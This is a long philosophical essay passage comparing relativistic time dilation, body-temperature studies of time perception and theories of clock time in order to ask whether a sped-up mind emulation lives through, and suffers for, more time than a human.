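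Travel in flat spacetime multiplies the time a person lives between two meetings by a factor between 0 and 1. If someone who coasts from one meeting to the other lives ten years between them, anyone who takes another route lives less than ten. Changing a program's speed can multiply the number of processes it completes in a given time by any factor from zero, when engineers pause it, up to the limit of the hardware. A paused program resembles a traveller at almost the speed of light, since both reach the future having lived through little or no time. A program running faster than normal has no counterpart among travellers who leave a stay-at-home twin and return.

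In general relativity, a freely falling path replaces the straight line. If you throw a clock straight up and catch it two seconds later, it will be ahead of one that stayed in your other hand by about a third of a millionth of a billionth of a second, because it gains time from its height and loses only half as much from its speed. The rule is slightly weaker with gravity, since a freely falling path is guaranteed to have the greatest proper time only among paths close to it.

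Such gains stay small near the Earth. A clock at rest far outside the planet's gravity would gain about 22 milliseconds a year on one at the surface, ignoring the Sun and everything else. An emulation running one part in a million faster than its neighbour would gain more than a thousand times as much.

### What the traveller and the upload would see

The crews calculate the figure of 0.6 after allowing for the time light takes to reach them, so it differs from the rate they would see through a telescope. Suppose the twin at home sends a flash of light towards the ship once a year. On the way out, the ship flies away from the flashes, so in the Earth's frame they reach it 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 years apart. The ship's clock records 0.6 of that, or three years, so the traveller sees life at home at one third of its normal speed. On the way back, the ship flies towards the flashes and meets them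 1 ÷ (1 + 0.8) = 0.56 years apart in the Earth's frame. That is four months by the ship's clock, so the traveller now sees life at home at three times its normal speed.

Physicists call this the relativistic Doppler effect. With β for the speed as a fraction of the speed of light, the apparent rate on the way out is

√((1 − β)/(1 + β))

and on the way back it is the inverse. At β = 0.8 these come to 1/3 and 3. Three years of watching at one third speed show the traveller one year of events at home, and three years at triple speed show the other nine. The traveller sees all ten years, with no gap at the turn. The 6.4 years that the traveller's reckoning assigned to the turn come from switching frames, and nothing in the telescope corresponds to them except that the picture speeds up.

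The twin at home sees the turn four years after it happens, because the light has to travel four light years. That twin therefore sees the traveller slowed down for nine years and sped up for only one.

| Who is watching | Slow part | Fast part | Total seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller, watching home | 3 years at one third speed | 3 years at triple speed | 10 years of events in 6 years |
| Twin at home, watching the ship | 9 years at one third speed | 1 year at triple speed | 6 years of events in 10 years |
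| Thousandfold upload, watching a room for an hour | The whole hour, at a thousandth of normal speed | None | 1 hour of events in 1,000 hours' worth of steps |

An upload running at a thousand times normal speed sees events through a video camera in the same slow motion whether the camera is moving towards them or away. A mug that falls off a table takes about 0.4 seconds to reach the floor, and in that time the upload goes through as many steps as it would in about six and a half minutes at normal speed.

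The traveller and the upload also differ in the colours they see. The ship's motion changes the arrival rate of light-wave crests by the same factor as that of the yearly flashes, so green light from home arrives as infrared on the way out and as ultraviolet on the way back. The upload's camera records green as green, and the engineers can pass the colour on unchanged. They would have to raise the pitch of sounds, however, because a voice at 200 vibrations a second would reach the upload as one vibration every five seconds of subjective time, far too low for a human ear. The upload's perceptions therefore depend on how the engineers build its senses, whereas the traveller's view of home follows from the ship's motion alone.

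### The sealed virtual world

All these differences involve something outside the emulation, such as a clock, a neighbour or a mug. A supporter of the comparison can reply that the mind need not interact with anything outside. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mention that an upload might live in a simulated world instead of controlling a robot body. If the mind and its whole world, including the virtual watches and mugs, run a thousand times faster, nobody inside will notice any change.

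The reply is correct that the inhabitants couldn't notice how fast the program runs. The program computes each state of the virtual world from the state before. At the five-millionth state, the inhabitants' watches show the same time and the inhabitants have the same thoughts whether the machine took a minute or a week to get there. An inhabitant can compare only things that occur within the world. Mogensen argues similarly that if the real pace of time itself changed, our own pace would change with it, and presumably we wouldn't notice.

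The travelling twin feels the ship turn around, whereas an emulation in a sealed world feels nothing when engineers change the hardware's clock speed, or even when they switch the machine off for a year and then resume from the same state.

But the machine still stands in a room where time passes at the ordinary rate. If a caesium clock in that room is connected to a display in the virtual world, the inhabitants see it tick once every 17 minutes by their virtual watches. A caesium clock carried from Earth onto the ship, however, ticks in step with the ship's other clocks once aboard, because every clock on board measures the same proper time.

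A real computer would not be perfectly sealed off from its surroundings either. Suppose stray particles from space flip a bit in its memory once a day, and the engineers leave the error visible to the inhabitants. At normal speed the inhabitants would notice a glitch every day, but at a thousandfold speed they would notice one only every two years and nine months by their own calendar. The particles arrive at a rate set by time in the room, so inhabitants who kept good records could work out that their world had sped up. Error correction can hide these glitches, but the ship's passengers have no such evidence to find because their process rate has not changed.

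The ship and the sealed world both look unchanged from inside, but for different reasons. A supporter of the process-count view may answer that a clock nobody inside can see is irrelevant to how long a pain inside lasts. That may be right, but the ship doesn't support it, because an hour's pain on board lasts an hour by the watch and also contains an hour's worth of steps.

### Could anything slow a whole body?

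Kalish imagines a warlock who slows every process in a listener's brain and body to a tenth of its usual speed. Relativity is the only known way to do anything like this to a real body. A commenter on Mogensen's working paper imagined two identical brains, one going through the same events twice as fast as the other, and allowed that this may be physically impossible except through relativity. The commenter didn't think a theory of consciousness should depend on such details, and suggested letting the brains differ a little, as long as corresponding events still happened twice as fast in one of them.

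The concession seems right within ordinary physics. The speed of a brain's chemistry depends on constants such as the mass and charge of the electron, which nobody can adjust. Heating or cooling a brain changes the speed of different reactions by different amounts, which was also Lewis's worry about the frozen traveller.

A brain on a fast ship, or inside the heavy shell, can take twice as long as its twin to go through the same events, as timed by an outside observer. But measured by a clock next to each brain, the two take equally long. So relativity doesn't provide the commenter's imagined case either, because that case requires brains whose processes run at different rates by their own local clocks.

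The warlock's spell has the same ambiguity. If it also slows the atoms in the listener's body, a caesium clock implanted in the body would run at a tenth of its normal speed, and no measurement inside the body could distinguish the spell from time dilation. Supporters of both views could accept that the listener would live through one minute while the friend lived through ten, so this perfectly uniform slowing is the least useful version for deciding between the views. If the spell doesn't slow the atoms, the implanted clock shows ten minutes while the brain does one minute's work, and supporters of the two views would disagree about how much time the listener lived through.

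The commenter's suggestion avoids the problem by not requiring a perfect match. An emulation avoids it too, because it isn't a perfect match either: its hardware differs from a brain, and its atoms move at their usual speed.

### Warming one body

For a century, psychologists have been slightly changing the speed of human bodies, for example by warming them. This resembles running a program faster more than it resembles travelling fast, because the laboratory's clock is unaffected and any change in the person's pace can be measured against it.

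In an experiment published in 1927, François warmed three young women by diathermy, which passes a high-frequency electric current through the body. According to *Body Temperature and the Sense of Time*, an English translation of the article with a commentary, the women either tapped at a steady rate, usually three times a second, or adjusted a metronome until they judged it to be beating four times a second. When they were warmer, they produced shorter intervals and gave longer estimates of durations. Both results fit an internal clock that ticks faster when the body is warmer, because a woman would reach a given number of ticks sooner and count more ticks during a fixed interval.

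The physiologist Hudson Hoagland reached a similar idea in 1933 when his wife had a fever. He asked her to count to sixty at what she judged to be one count per second, and she finished sooner when her temperature was higher. He proposed that the brain contains a chemical clock whose reactions speed up with heat.

*Feeling the heat* (1995), a review by Wearden and Penton-Voak, collected the experiments from 1927 to 1993 and plotted the change in the rate of subjective time against the change in body temperature for each. In almost every case, the rate rose when people were warmer than normal. It fell when they were cooler, though few experimenters had tried cooling. Most of the studies used durations under 100 seconds, which participants probably measured by counting.

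*Frequency matters* (Hines, Poulter and colleagues, 2023) describes three of the best-known experiments on body temperature and time estimation. Hancock put people in a heated helmet and asked them to estimate intervals of 1, 11 and 41 seconds. When their heads were 0.8 °C warmer than in a placebo condition, they ended the one-second interval after 0.98 seconds instead of 1.06, and the 41-second interval after 40 seconds instead of 46. Baddeley tested twenty divers in cold water. When they were 1.3 °C cooler, they took about 70 seconds to count out a minute instead of 64. Aschoff studied people whose body temperature varied naturally over several days in an underground isolation unit. A participant who was a few tenths of a degree warmer might reproduce a ten-second interval a full second faster, although the average correlation across seven people was modest, at −0.37.

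As a rule of thumb, a chemical reaction runs two to three times as fast when the temperature rises by 10 °C. A clock that followed this rule would run about 9 to 15 per cent faster when 1.3 °C warmer, and the divers' counting differed by 9 per cent. For Hancock's 0.8 °C, the rule gives 6 to 9 per cent, and his participants sped up by 8 per cent on the short interval but 15 per cent on the long one. These changes are roughly the size expected from a chemical clock. However, a single faster clock should speed up both intervals by the same percentage, unless something such as a fixed delay in responding masks part of the effect on the short one.

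### A faster clock or a more excited person?

Heat also makes people uncomfortable and alert. *Feeling the heat* treats a change in arousal as the most promising explanation of the results, ahead of a direct effect on the brain's chemistry. Penton-Voak, Edwards and colleagues later tried to speed up people's internal clocks with trains of clicks instead of heat. They found that judgements of duration changed as though a clock had been running about 10 per cent faster.

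Hines and colleagues think temperature has an effect of its own. They point out that counting speed rose with body temperature in 16 of Baddeley's 20 divers (median correlation 0.5), but with heart rate in only 12 (median 0.2). In a more recent study of people in a bath, those with faster heartbeats gave more accurate time estimates, not shorter ones. This counts against heart rate as the cause, but heart rate is only one sign of arousal.

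Hines and colleagues propose that the clock is the theta rhythm, a regular wave of electrical activity in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. The rhythm runs faster in warmer rats. If a brain has learned that ten theta cycles make a second, and warmth shortens those ten cycles to 0.9 seconds, the animal or person will respond too early. Hines and colleagues also suggest that one cycle, about an eighth of a second, may be one "cognitive moment". In one experiment they cite, a rat approaching a fork seemed to represent the left and right arms in turn, one per cycle.

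That would make the theta cycle an attractive step for a process count, but the same review reports that theta slows down when a rat is somewhere new, and that several kinds of anti-anxiety drug also slow it. If theta cycles were the steps that mattered and humans were like rats in this respect, an hour-long headache would involve less experienced time in an unfamiliar town than in a familiar one. It seems more likely that theta is one process among many, and that its speed can change without the rest of the mind speeding up or slowing down.

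A hot-tub experiment gives more direct evidence that heat doesn't speed up a whole mind. In *Core body temperature speeds up temporal processing and choice behavior under deadlines*, van Maanen, van der Mijn and colleagues (2019) recruited 29 young men and excluded two who didn't follow the instructions. The men learned to mark out one second with two button presses, then repeated this without feedback before getting into a tub, after 20 minutes in it, and after an hour or once their core temperature reached 38.5 °C. The water was at 36 °C on one visit and 38 °C on the other. From the first test in the water to the second, the men's intervals shortened at 38 °C relative to 36 °C by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their heart rates also rose, so the experiment can't separate the effects of heat and arousal.

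The men also had to decide within a second which of two flickering circles flickered more often. In the usual model of such choices, a person gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold, and can answer sooner by gathering it faster or by requiring less of it. Heat lowered the threshold but did not systematically speed up evidence-gathering, and in the hot tub the men whose intervals had shortened most tended to gather evidence more slowly. A faster processor would have sped up both timing and evidence-gathering. Van Maanen and colleagues suggest that the men were losing concentration. They also consider that heat might affect the threshold directly, along with timing, which would leave open how much of the effect comes from a faster clock.

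### Why these experiments don't measure how long an hour feels

In all these experiments, people tap, count, press a button or estimate a number of seconds. *Feeling the heat* infers the "rate of subjective time" from such behaviour. Mogensen classes tasks of this kind as measures of judged duration, not felt duration.

A man who times a minute with a wristwatch that runs 10 per cent fast will stop too early, but this doesn't show that he experiences more in each minute than other people do. A fast internal clock could mislead a person in the same way without changing the rest of their experience. To distinguish a fast internal clock from faster experience, researchers would need some sign that experience had sped up, such as an ability to see flicker in a light that normally looks steady.

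The evidence for such signs is thin, even when people say that time slowed down. Mogensen cites an experiment in which Stetson and colleagues put people through a frightening free fall and found no sign that their vision picked out events more finely than usual. He also describes a 2020 study by Mioni and colleagues that comes closer to adjusting the speed of perception. They applied a weak alternating current to people's heads to speed up or slow down the alpha rhythm, a brain wave of 8 to 12 cycles a second that some researchers link to a frame rate of perception. The change altered how long things seemed to last. But participants had to say whether a stimulus was as long as one they had learned earlier, so this study too tested judged duration.

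## Whether clocks measure duration or make it

A watch that runs 10 per cent fast is wrong because the amount of time that has passed doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Philosophers of physics disagree about what it does depend on, and their disagreement bears on fast minds. If duration is a feature of spacetime that clocks measure, a mind that goes through a thousand hours' worth of steps in an hour may be like a fast watch, whose extra ticks add no time. The case for tying a mind's time to its own processes looks stronger if duration consists only of relations among processes.

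### The length of a worldline

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in *Philosophy of Physics* (2012), presents relativity primarily as a theory of spacetime geometry. On this reading, a traveller's worldline has a length, the proper time, even if the traveller carries no clock.

Slavov (2026) defends this reading in *Timekeeping Beyond Human Whim* and explains Maudlin's test for a good clock. Suppose a clock assigns the numbers 1, 3 and 7 to three events on its worldline. The differences are 2 and 4, so the clock is accurate only if the first stretch of worldline is half as long as the second. The test depends on ratios, not on the unit. A clock that ran steadily at a thousand times the usual rate would assign 1,000, 3,000 and 7,000 to the same events and would pass, although its "seconds" would be milliseconds.

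So an emulation that runs steadily at a thousandfold speed isn't a bad clock, even on the geometrical reading. But a defender of proper time can make a better argument from the same test. An optical strontium clock oscillates about 47,000 times as often as a caesium clock, and nobody concludes that 47,000 times as much time passes for the strontium. Slavov distinguishes units of time, which people choose, from the quantity those units measure, which people don't. By that distinction, the emulation's count describes the same hour in finer units.

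A supporter of the process-count view can accept all of this, because the view is about what makes a pain bad, and the geometry of spacetime doesn't determine that.

The comparison with a fast watch also assumes that a fast mind gets something wrong. Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, imagines two people, Quickly and Slowly, who have always differed in how they perceive time. Slowly experiences a one-second flash the way Quickly experiences a two-second flash. Both have working perceptual systems, so Lee sees no need to say that either misperceives the flash. He mentions the possibility that people experience outside durations relative to processes in their own brains, as they may experience sizes relative to their own bodies. If so, a mind could be fast without being mistaken.

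### Why moving clocks slow down

On the dynamical reading, the explanation of time dilation starts with what clocks are made of. In *How to teach special relativity* (1976), the physicist John Bell used a simple model of an atom in which one electron orbits a heavy nucleus. He applied the ordinary laws of electricity and magnetism, together with the relativistic formula for the electron's momentum, to calculate what happens as the atom slowly picks up speed. The orbit contracts and the electron takes longer to go round, by the amounts that relativity predicts. At four-fifths of the speed of light, each orbit takes five-thirds as long as it did at rest. Bell did the whole calculation in one frame, without assuming that the laws are the same in every frame.

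The philosopher Harvey Brown developed this approach in his book *Physical Relativity* (2005). In *The behaviour of rods and clocks in general relativity* (2009), he argues that a clock's readings match the length of its worldline because the clock follows the laws that govern its parts. He contrasts clocks with thermometers. A thermometer shows a patient's temperature because heat passes between the patient and the mercury, but spacetime doesn't act on a clock in any such way.

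Brown supports this with a theory of gravity that Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 2004, which contains two metrics, or fields that assign lengths to worldlines. Clocks follow only one of them, because of how Bekenstein assumed matter interacts with each. A metric alone therefore doesn't explain what clocks read. The physicist Clifford Will, whom Brown quotes, concludes instead that proper time is a property of spacetime, "not of the clocks used to measure it", because clocks made of different materials give the same result. Brown replies that this agreement depends on a substantial further assumption, roughly that special relativity holds in every small region for all the forces within matter.

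*Gravitation and cosmology with York time* (2016) goes further than Brown, describing proper time as "intrinsically dynamical" and inseparable from the behaviour of physical systems. Others, including Yuri Balashov and Michel Janssen, treat the geometry of spacetime as more fundamental. Both views predict the same clock readings, so the twins' elapsed times of ten and six years can't show which is right.

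The dynamical reading supports the process-count view less than it may seem to. If a clock's rate comes from its own workings, a mind's time might too. But the slowing on a ship comes from a symmetry shared by the laws for all the forces in matter, and engineers who speed up an emulation don't change those laws.

On the dynamical reading, clocks don't create their own duration either. Brown (2024), in *The different faces of time in physics*, credits the Irish physicist George FitzGerald with the view that duration defines a clock, not the other way round. FitzGerald had noticed that the Earth's rotation, then the best clock available, was probably not steady, because the tides slow it. We can call the rotation unsteady only by comparing it with some other standard. On Brown's account, that standard is the time in the equations for electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. At least until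 someone unifies these forces, he calls it a miracle that their equations all conform to one standard.

An emulation's hardware obeys the same equations. They give the time a transistor takes to switch, and engineers calculate from it how many steps the machine can take per second. So the dynamical explanation of the emulation's speed already uses proper time. *Reconsidering Relativistic Causality* (2007) adds that one can accept Brown's point about clocks without holding that a quantity has meaning for time only if it represents instrument readings.

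### Einstein's watch

In his 1905 paper, Einstein considers replacing "time" with "the position of the small hand of my watch". He finds this satisfactory for events at the watch's location, and the rest of his definition deals with events elsewhere. This suggests an argument for the process-count view. A mind's internal clock is where the mind is, so one could define the mind's time by that clock, as Einstein defined local time by a watch.

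But Einstein requires the same kind of clock at every place. When he adds a second clock at a distant point, it must be one "in all respects resembling" the first. In his popular book *Relativity*, he likewise asks for clocks of identical construction.

The requirement matters even for clocks at rest in the same frame. Suppose a caesium clock times a flash of light at one end of a laboratory, and an emulation's internal clock, running a thousand times faster, times one at the other end. Light would travel at 300,000 kilometres a second by the first clock and 300 by the second. Einstein's principle that light has one speed would then fail unless someone converted the readings to a common unit. That conversion removes the factor of a thousand that the process-count view depends on.

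Brown reports that in 1949 Einstein confessed to the "sin" of having treated rods and clocks as basic, when a complete theory would explain them as arrangements of moving atoms. He had made the same point in 1921. Defining a mind's time by an internal clock, without a theory of why that clock is a good one, would repeat what he regretted. Einstein's definition of time was also meant only to assign times to events. It gives no reason to think that a pain lasts longer when a clock inside the sufferer ticks more often.

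### Clocks that keep in step

The physicist Julian Barbour takes the more radical view, in *The Nature of Time* (2009), that intervals of time are "created by what the universe does". In Newton's view, an interval would be the same whatever the universe did during it.

He argues from the history of astronomy. Time measured by the Sun and time measured by the stars drift apart by up to about 15 minutes over a year. Ptolemy, writing around 150 CE, chose the stars because his theory of the Sun and Moon predicted eclipses well only with star time. Star time was a good measure because the stars' motion fitted together with other motions. In the 1890s, astronomers found that the Moon seemed to be speeding up in a way Newton's laws didn't explain. Most guessed correctly that the Earth's rotation was slowing. They then looked for a better measure of time, and defined it as whatever makes Newton's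 laws hold for the solar system as a whole.

Barbour writes this as a formula. Take two snapshots of the solar system in quick succession. Let δdᵢ be the distance that body i has moved between them and mᵢ its mass. Let E be the system's total energy and V its potential energy, the part that depends on how far apart the bodies are. The time between the snapshots is

δt = √( Σ mᵢ(δdᵢ)² / 2(E − V) )

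The time comes from the motions of all the bodies together, with no clock on the right-hand side. Other things being equal, more movement gives more time. That sounds like the process-count view, on which more time passes for a fast mind because more happens in it.

The formula's denominator prevents this conclusion. E − V is the energy of motion, which grows with the square of speed. If the bodies in a second system all move twice as fast, they cover twice the distance between the same two snapshots. The numerator and denominator are then both four times as large, and δt stays the same. The formula measures how much has happened and corrects for how fast it was happening. A process count has no such correction, so it rises when engineers speed up a program.

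Barbour concludes that we should define clocks by how they keep in step with each other, instead of defining a single clock. Clocks that don't keep in step "are useless", he writes, because people couldn't keep appointments by them. *The role of time in relational quantum theories* (2011) states a related requirement. A measure of time is relational, in the sense the paper takes from the physicist Ernst Mach, only if it is internal to the system, unique, and derived from the motions of the whole system. A mind's step count is internal, but it leaves out nearly everything else that is moving.

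*Machian Time Is To Be Abstracted From What Change?* (2012) objects that Barbour's argument for why clocks keep in step is circular, because he obtains the formula by rearranging the conservation of energy and then uses the conservation of energy to show that different systems agree. It also objects that the argument can't carry over to general relativity, where distant clocks need a procedure to synchronise them. The twins' clocks don't keep in step. *A Shape Dynamics Tutorial* (2014) suggests that what remains of the idea after Einstein is that everyone's local measurements still fit together into one spacetime. The twins' readings of ten and six years fit together in this way because each follows from the path its clock took.

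The circularity is a problem for Barbour's explanation of the agreement, but the agreement itself is observed, so a defender of proper time can use it without his explanation.

### Mr Smith's pulse

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap allowed the widest choice of clock. In *Philosophical Foundations of Physics* (1966), which Slavov criticises, Carnap holds that we need a rule for equal times before we can discover whether a process has equal periods, and that we can choose the rule. For example, we could count the beats of a Mr Smith's pulse as equally spaced. Whenever Smith ran for a bus and his pulse sped up, every pendulum and planet would slow down by that standard. Carnap thinks this description would be true but needlessly complicated.

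Even so, Carnap finds a difference between Smith's pulse and a pendulum. If a hundred swings of a short pendulum match sixty-two of a long one today, they will match tomorrow. The Earth's rotation and the vibrations of atoms also keep such a constant ratio, and Carnap calls it "a fact of nature" that so many processes do. Smith's pulse keeps a constant ratio with little except other rhythms in his body, such as the pulse in his neck.

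Slavov objects that Carnap makes it sound as if instruments create what they measure. If a clock flown round the world at high speed showed no time dilation, physicists would say that a clock had gone wrong, which makes sense only if clocks are meant to track something. A conventionalist can answer that relativity itself includes a convention, since textbooks often define proper time by a particular device, a pulse of light bouncing between mirrors. Slavov grants that we can choose any cycle, but points out that no choice makes the travelling twin's path longer than the path of the twin at home. His point holds only if both twins carry the same kind of clock. If the traveller's clock is an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain, and the other twin's is an ordinary brain, the traveller's clock counts 6,000 years' worth of time while the other counts ten.

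We can test the inference from relational time to a mind's own time by asking why proper time has a place in physics. Even for Brown, Barbour and Carnap, it has one because very different processes agree on it. If an emulation runs at a constant speed, its steps keep pace with pendulums and atoms, so they belong to Carnap's large class, but then they measure the same time as the other members. If the engineers vary its speed during the day, its steps agree only with one another, as Smith's pulse agrees with the pulse in his neck, and by the emulation's count the whole universe slows down whenever they speed up the machine.

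Physics doesn't give the emulation its own kind of time in either case. To say that its hour contains more than ours, one has to count a step in one mind as equal to a step in another. Physicists comparing clocks measure how many strontium cycles match one caesium cycle and convert, rather than counting the cycles as equal.

### Observers inside the physics

Theories that put observers into the physics might seem to offer more help. Adlam (2024), in *How Do We Observe Relational Observables?*, starts from the standard interpretation of general relativity, on which the physical facts are relations, such as a pendulum's velocity when a nearby clock reads a certain time. The pendulum's position at a point labelled only by coordinates isn't a physical fact. Adlam writes that on this approach physical time is "in some sense a product of our internal perspective", so an account of time has to include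 something about observers.

She assumes that experience can depend only on what is physically real, and she prefers to look for the relevant relations inside the brain. An obvious candidate is a fact of the form "this brain is in state ψ when its internal clock reads t". That would give each mind its own clock as part of the physics of its experience, which is close to what supporters of the process-count view would want.

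Adlam finds it insufficient. If such a fact is true, it is true timelessly, like every other fact of the same form about the brain's whole life, so it doesn't explain why a person experiences one moment and not all of them at once. She proposes that experience depends on relations in the brain that connect memories and sensations with decisions. Someone who is still deciding on Monday whether to bake a cake can't already know that they will eat it on Tuesday. An agent therefore has to experience itself as located at a time.

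If this account works, it explains why experience has a "now", but not how long an experience lasts. The relations Adlam describes could span any amount of proper time. She doesn't propose counting decisions as steps, which would make an hour of pain shorter for a patient who lay still and decided little than for one who kept reaching for the bell.

### A measure for one mind

A supporter of the process-count view may reply that this agreement among clocks is irrelevant. Astronomers need a shared time to predict eclipses, and other people need one to keep appointments, but a person in pain has no such need. As Mogensen notes, it is natural to assess how well someone's life goes from that person's own perspective. Smith's pulse may therefore be the right standard for Smith, even if it is useless for astronomy.

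The reply succeeds against the argument that a step count can't matter because it makes a poor clock, since a measure doesn't have to be useful in physics to matter to someone who is suffering.

It is most persuasive for a sealed virtual world. Suppose the program includes virtual planets and pendulums, and everything in it runs at a thousand times normal speed. The inhabitants would find that many different processes, including their own thoughts, stay in step, and they could work out a time from the virtual planets as astronomers did from the real ones. Measured this way, a thousand hours pass for each hour in the room. Barbour would presumably object that the machine is part of a larger universe, and that only the whole universe keeps perfect time. But someone who thinks duration is only agreement among processes can't dismiss the inhabitants' time as an illusion.

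Ordinary brains fit the reply less well, because their internal clocks may not agree with one another. When people see or hear a series of identical stimuli, one that differs from the rest often seems to last longer. Lee cites work by Vani Pariyadath and David Eagleman on whether this illusion stretches all of experience. A sound that differed from the rest seemed to last longer, but a light flickering at the same moment didn't appear to flicker more slowly. Lee takes this and other evidence to suggest that the brain has several timing mechanisms instead of one. If so, "the mind's own time" doesn't yet refer to a single measure, even within one mind.

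A private measure also can't support the claim that made fast minds seem important, which is that a fast AI can suffer more in a second than a human does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's helper, who must choose which of two sufferers to help first, has to compare a second of an AI's pain with a second of a human's. If each mind's measure is valid only for that mind, the AI's thousand units and the human's one unit are not amounts of the same thing. The comparison is easiest between two runs of the same program, because each step in one run has an exact counterpart in the other. Even then, one would still have to argue that matching steps contain equal amounts of pain.

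That claim needs a defence because of a puzzle from Pruss (2020), who treats minds as clocks and points out that a real tick takes time. If two minds feel pleasure during each tick, and one mind's tick lasts twice as long, that mind seems to get twice as much pleasure from it. The only solution Pruss sees is to deny that there is pleasure at an instant and hold that pleasures and pains always occupy an interval. A supporter of the process-count view could accept this and say that a pain belongs to the whole step, however long the step takes.

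## Equal pains over unequal times

Pruss's worry about long ticks goes back to a puzzle about two headaches. In *A puzzle about pain and time*, Pruss (2016) imagines that Jim and Sally both live from 2000 to 2040, but Jim's life runs twice as fast, so he lives eighty subjective years to Sally's forty. Each has one headache, of the same constant intensity, from 2010 to 2015. Sally's lasts from her tenth subjective year to her fifteenth, and Jim's from his twentieth to his thirtieth.

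Over those five years, Jim has ten subjective years of headache and Sally has five, and Pruss finds it clear that Jim's life is worse. Yet at every moment they are in exactly the same pain, so it seems that neither is worse off. Pruss says either drugs or special relativity could explain Jim's speed, but which one it is affects the puzzle.

### Travel and drugs

A commenter called IanS replied that the relativistic version fails because Jim and Sally would have to be far apart for almost all of their lives, and pains that coincide in one frame would not coincide in another. Nobody can age faster than time passes in an inertial frame, so Jim has to be the one who stays at home. If Sally leaves at birth at 86.6 per cent of the speed of light, her clock runs at half the rate of his in the Earth's frame. In that frame, her headache from age 10 to 15 coincides with his from age 20 to 30. In the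 frame of her outbound ship, however, Jim is only five when she turns ten, and his headache starts 25 years after hers has stopped.

A version of the case that uses gravity avoids this objection. Sally is inside the heavy shell, where clocks run at half speed, and Jim is at rest far away. Because neither of them moves, they can agree on which moments of their lives coincide, and their headaches can match throughout. Jim's headache still lasts ten years by his own clock, and Sally's lasts five by hers. A defender of proper time must therefore say that Jim is worse off and reject the principle that people whose pains match at every moment are equally badly off. A supporter of the process-count view must do the same, because Jim's brain goes through twice as many steps.

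If drugs explain Jim's speed, he and Sally can live in the same house. Both headaches last five years by the same clock, but Jim's brain goes through twice as many processes. On the proper-time view, Jim and Sally are equally badly off, while on the process-count view, Jim's headache is twice as bad.

Another commenter, Heath White, thought the story contradicts itself: if Jim packs twice as much pain into each second, his pain can't be exactly like Sally's. Pruss answered that the pains are alike at each instant. Any instant in 2012 is one instant of Jim's subjective life and one of Sally's, and the pain is the same at both. That seems right, but two cars can be in the same place at the same instant and still differ in speed, because speed depends on where each car is just before and just after. A supporter of the process-count view can likewise say that two pains may match in intensity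 at every instant while one goes by faster.

Pruss himself comes close to this when he suggests that pains belong to intervals of mental life, much as some people conclude from Zeno's paradoxes that nothing moves *at* an instant. He also suggests that pains might register only at separate moments, of which Jim would have twice as many, or that time itself might come in smallest units, so that nobody could simply double the speed of a life.

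Six months later, Pruss (2016), in *Pleasure and pain are discrete*, turned the puzzle into a contradiction. Alice lives for one hour and feels a constant pleasure throughout. Bob lives for two hours. His first hour is exactly like Alice's, and his second repeats it. Chuck has the same stream of experience as Bob at double speed, so he lives for one hour. Pruss makes four assumptions:

1. Lives with the same stream of experience are equally pleasant overall, whatever their speed.
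2. Lives that fill the same period and match at every moment are equally pleasant overall.
3. If one life equals a second and the second equals a third, the first equals the third.
4. Living through a pleasant experience twice is better than living through it once.

By assumption 1, Chuck's life equals Bob's. By assumption 2, it equals Alice's, since the pleasure never varies. So Alice's life equals Bob's, which contradicts assumption 4. Pruss keeps all four assumptions and concludes that every pleasure must consist of a finite number of pieces rather than being continuous. Dropping an assumption would avoid the contradiction without such a large claim about every possible mind. A supporter of the process-count view can drop assumption 2, and a defender of proper time can drop assumption 1.

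IanS doubted that anyone could have the same experiences at double speed, since a record played too fast sounds very different. This objection doesn't apply to an emulation in a sealed virtual world, because the record speeds up along with the listener.

### An hour at double speed

Lee presents a choice between two sessions of pain, each an hour long by the clock and equally intense throughout. Just before one of them, the rate of neural processing in the patient's brain doubles. The patient knows that this hour will feel just like two ordinary hours, so the common-sense choice is the other session. Psychologists and economists who measure "experienced utility" add up a pain's intensity over clock time, which makes the sessions equal. Lee thinks most people would, on reflection, add it up over subjective time. They would have a reason to prefer the subjectively shorter pain even if it took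 much longer by the clock, though they might mind losing more of the day.

Lee rejects the natural explanation, which is that an hour of pain has a felt length that is part of what the pain is like and doubles when the brain speeds up. Lee calls such a measure a phenomenal metric and argues that it doesn't exist. The argument draws partly on the illusions that stretch a sound but not a simultaneous flicker, and partly on how the brain represents time. A melody reaches the ear as a pattern spread out over time, and the brain recodes it into a representation that holds a stretch of it all at once. Lee thinks experience depends on that finished representation. If so, hearing one note before another is a single short experience that presents both notes in order, rather than one experience followed by another. Such an experience can present its notes as close together or far apart, but an hour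 of pain is only a long series of these short experiences and has no felt length of its own.

Lee argues against the alternative of measuring felt length by how much information passes through experience each second. Hearing separates events in time more finely than sight does, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in hearing. Closing one's eyes cuts off much information without making time seem to speed up. And a creature with no internal clock could have detailed experiences but no sense of how long anything lasted.

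That leaves only how long a pain seems to have lasted when someone looks back on it. Lee admits that this is an odd thing for a pain's badness to depend on. A pain would be no more attractive if a doctor offered to alter the patient's memory immediately afterwards so that it seemed to have been short. Someone in a disorienting pain may also have no impression of how long it lasted. Lee accepts these difficulties and considers whether people should revise their preferences between "amounts" of pain.

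Lee's arguments don't refute the process-count view, because a process count is not a felt length. But they do remove its appeal here, which was that the speeded-up hour would feel like two. Defenders of proper time face a similar difficulty, because Lee argues that clock time isn't part of how a pain feels either. One can pair each moment t of a constant five-minute pain with the moment 3t of a fifteen-minute one, and both moments in each pair feel the same. If only the feeling at each moment matters, the longer pain is no worse.

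This undermines a short argument in Vacchablogga's blog post *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020). The author compares five minutes of pain at an ordinary subjective pace with ten minutes of the same pain while time seems to pass twice as fast. The author argues that the two pains are equally bad because what it is like to have them is the same, and a pain's intrinsic badness depends only on what it is like. If "what it is like" covers only the feeling at each moment, the same reasoning makes five minutes of ordinary pain as bad as fifteen, which is hard to believe. If it also covers the felt length of the whole pain, the argument assumes a phenomenal metric.

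Vacchablogga's argument against the opposing view is stronger. Vacchablogga suggests that the ten-minute pain still seems worse because we can describe it as ten one-minute pains and the shorter one as five, and more pain is worse than less. But more pain is worse only if other things are equal, and here the subjective pace differs.

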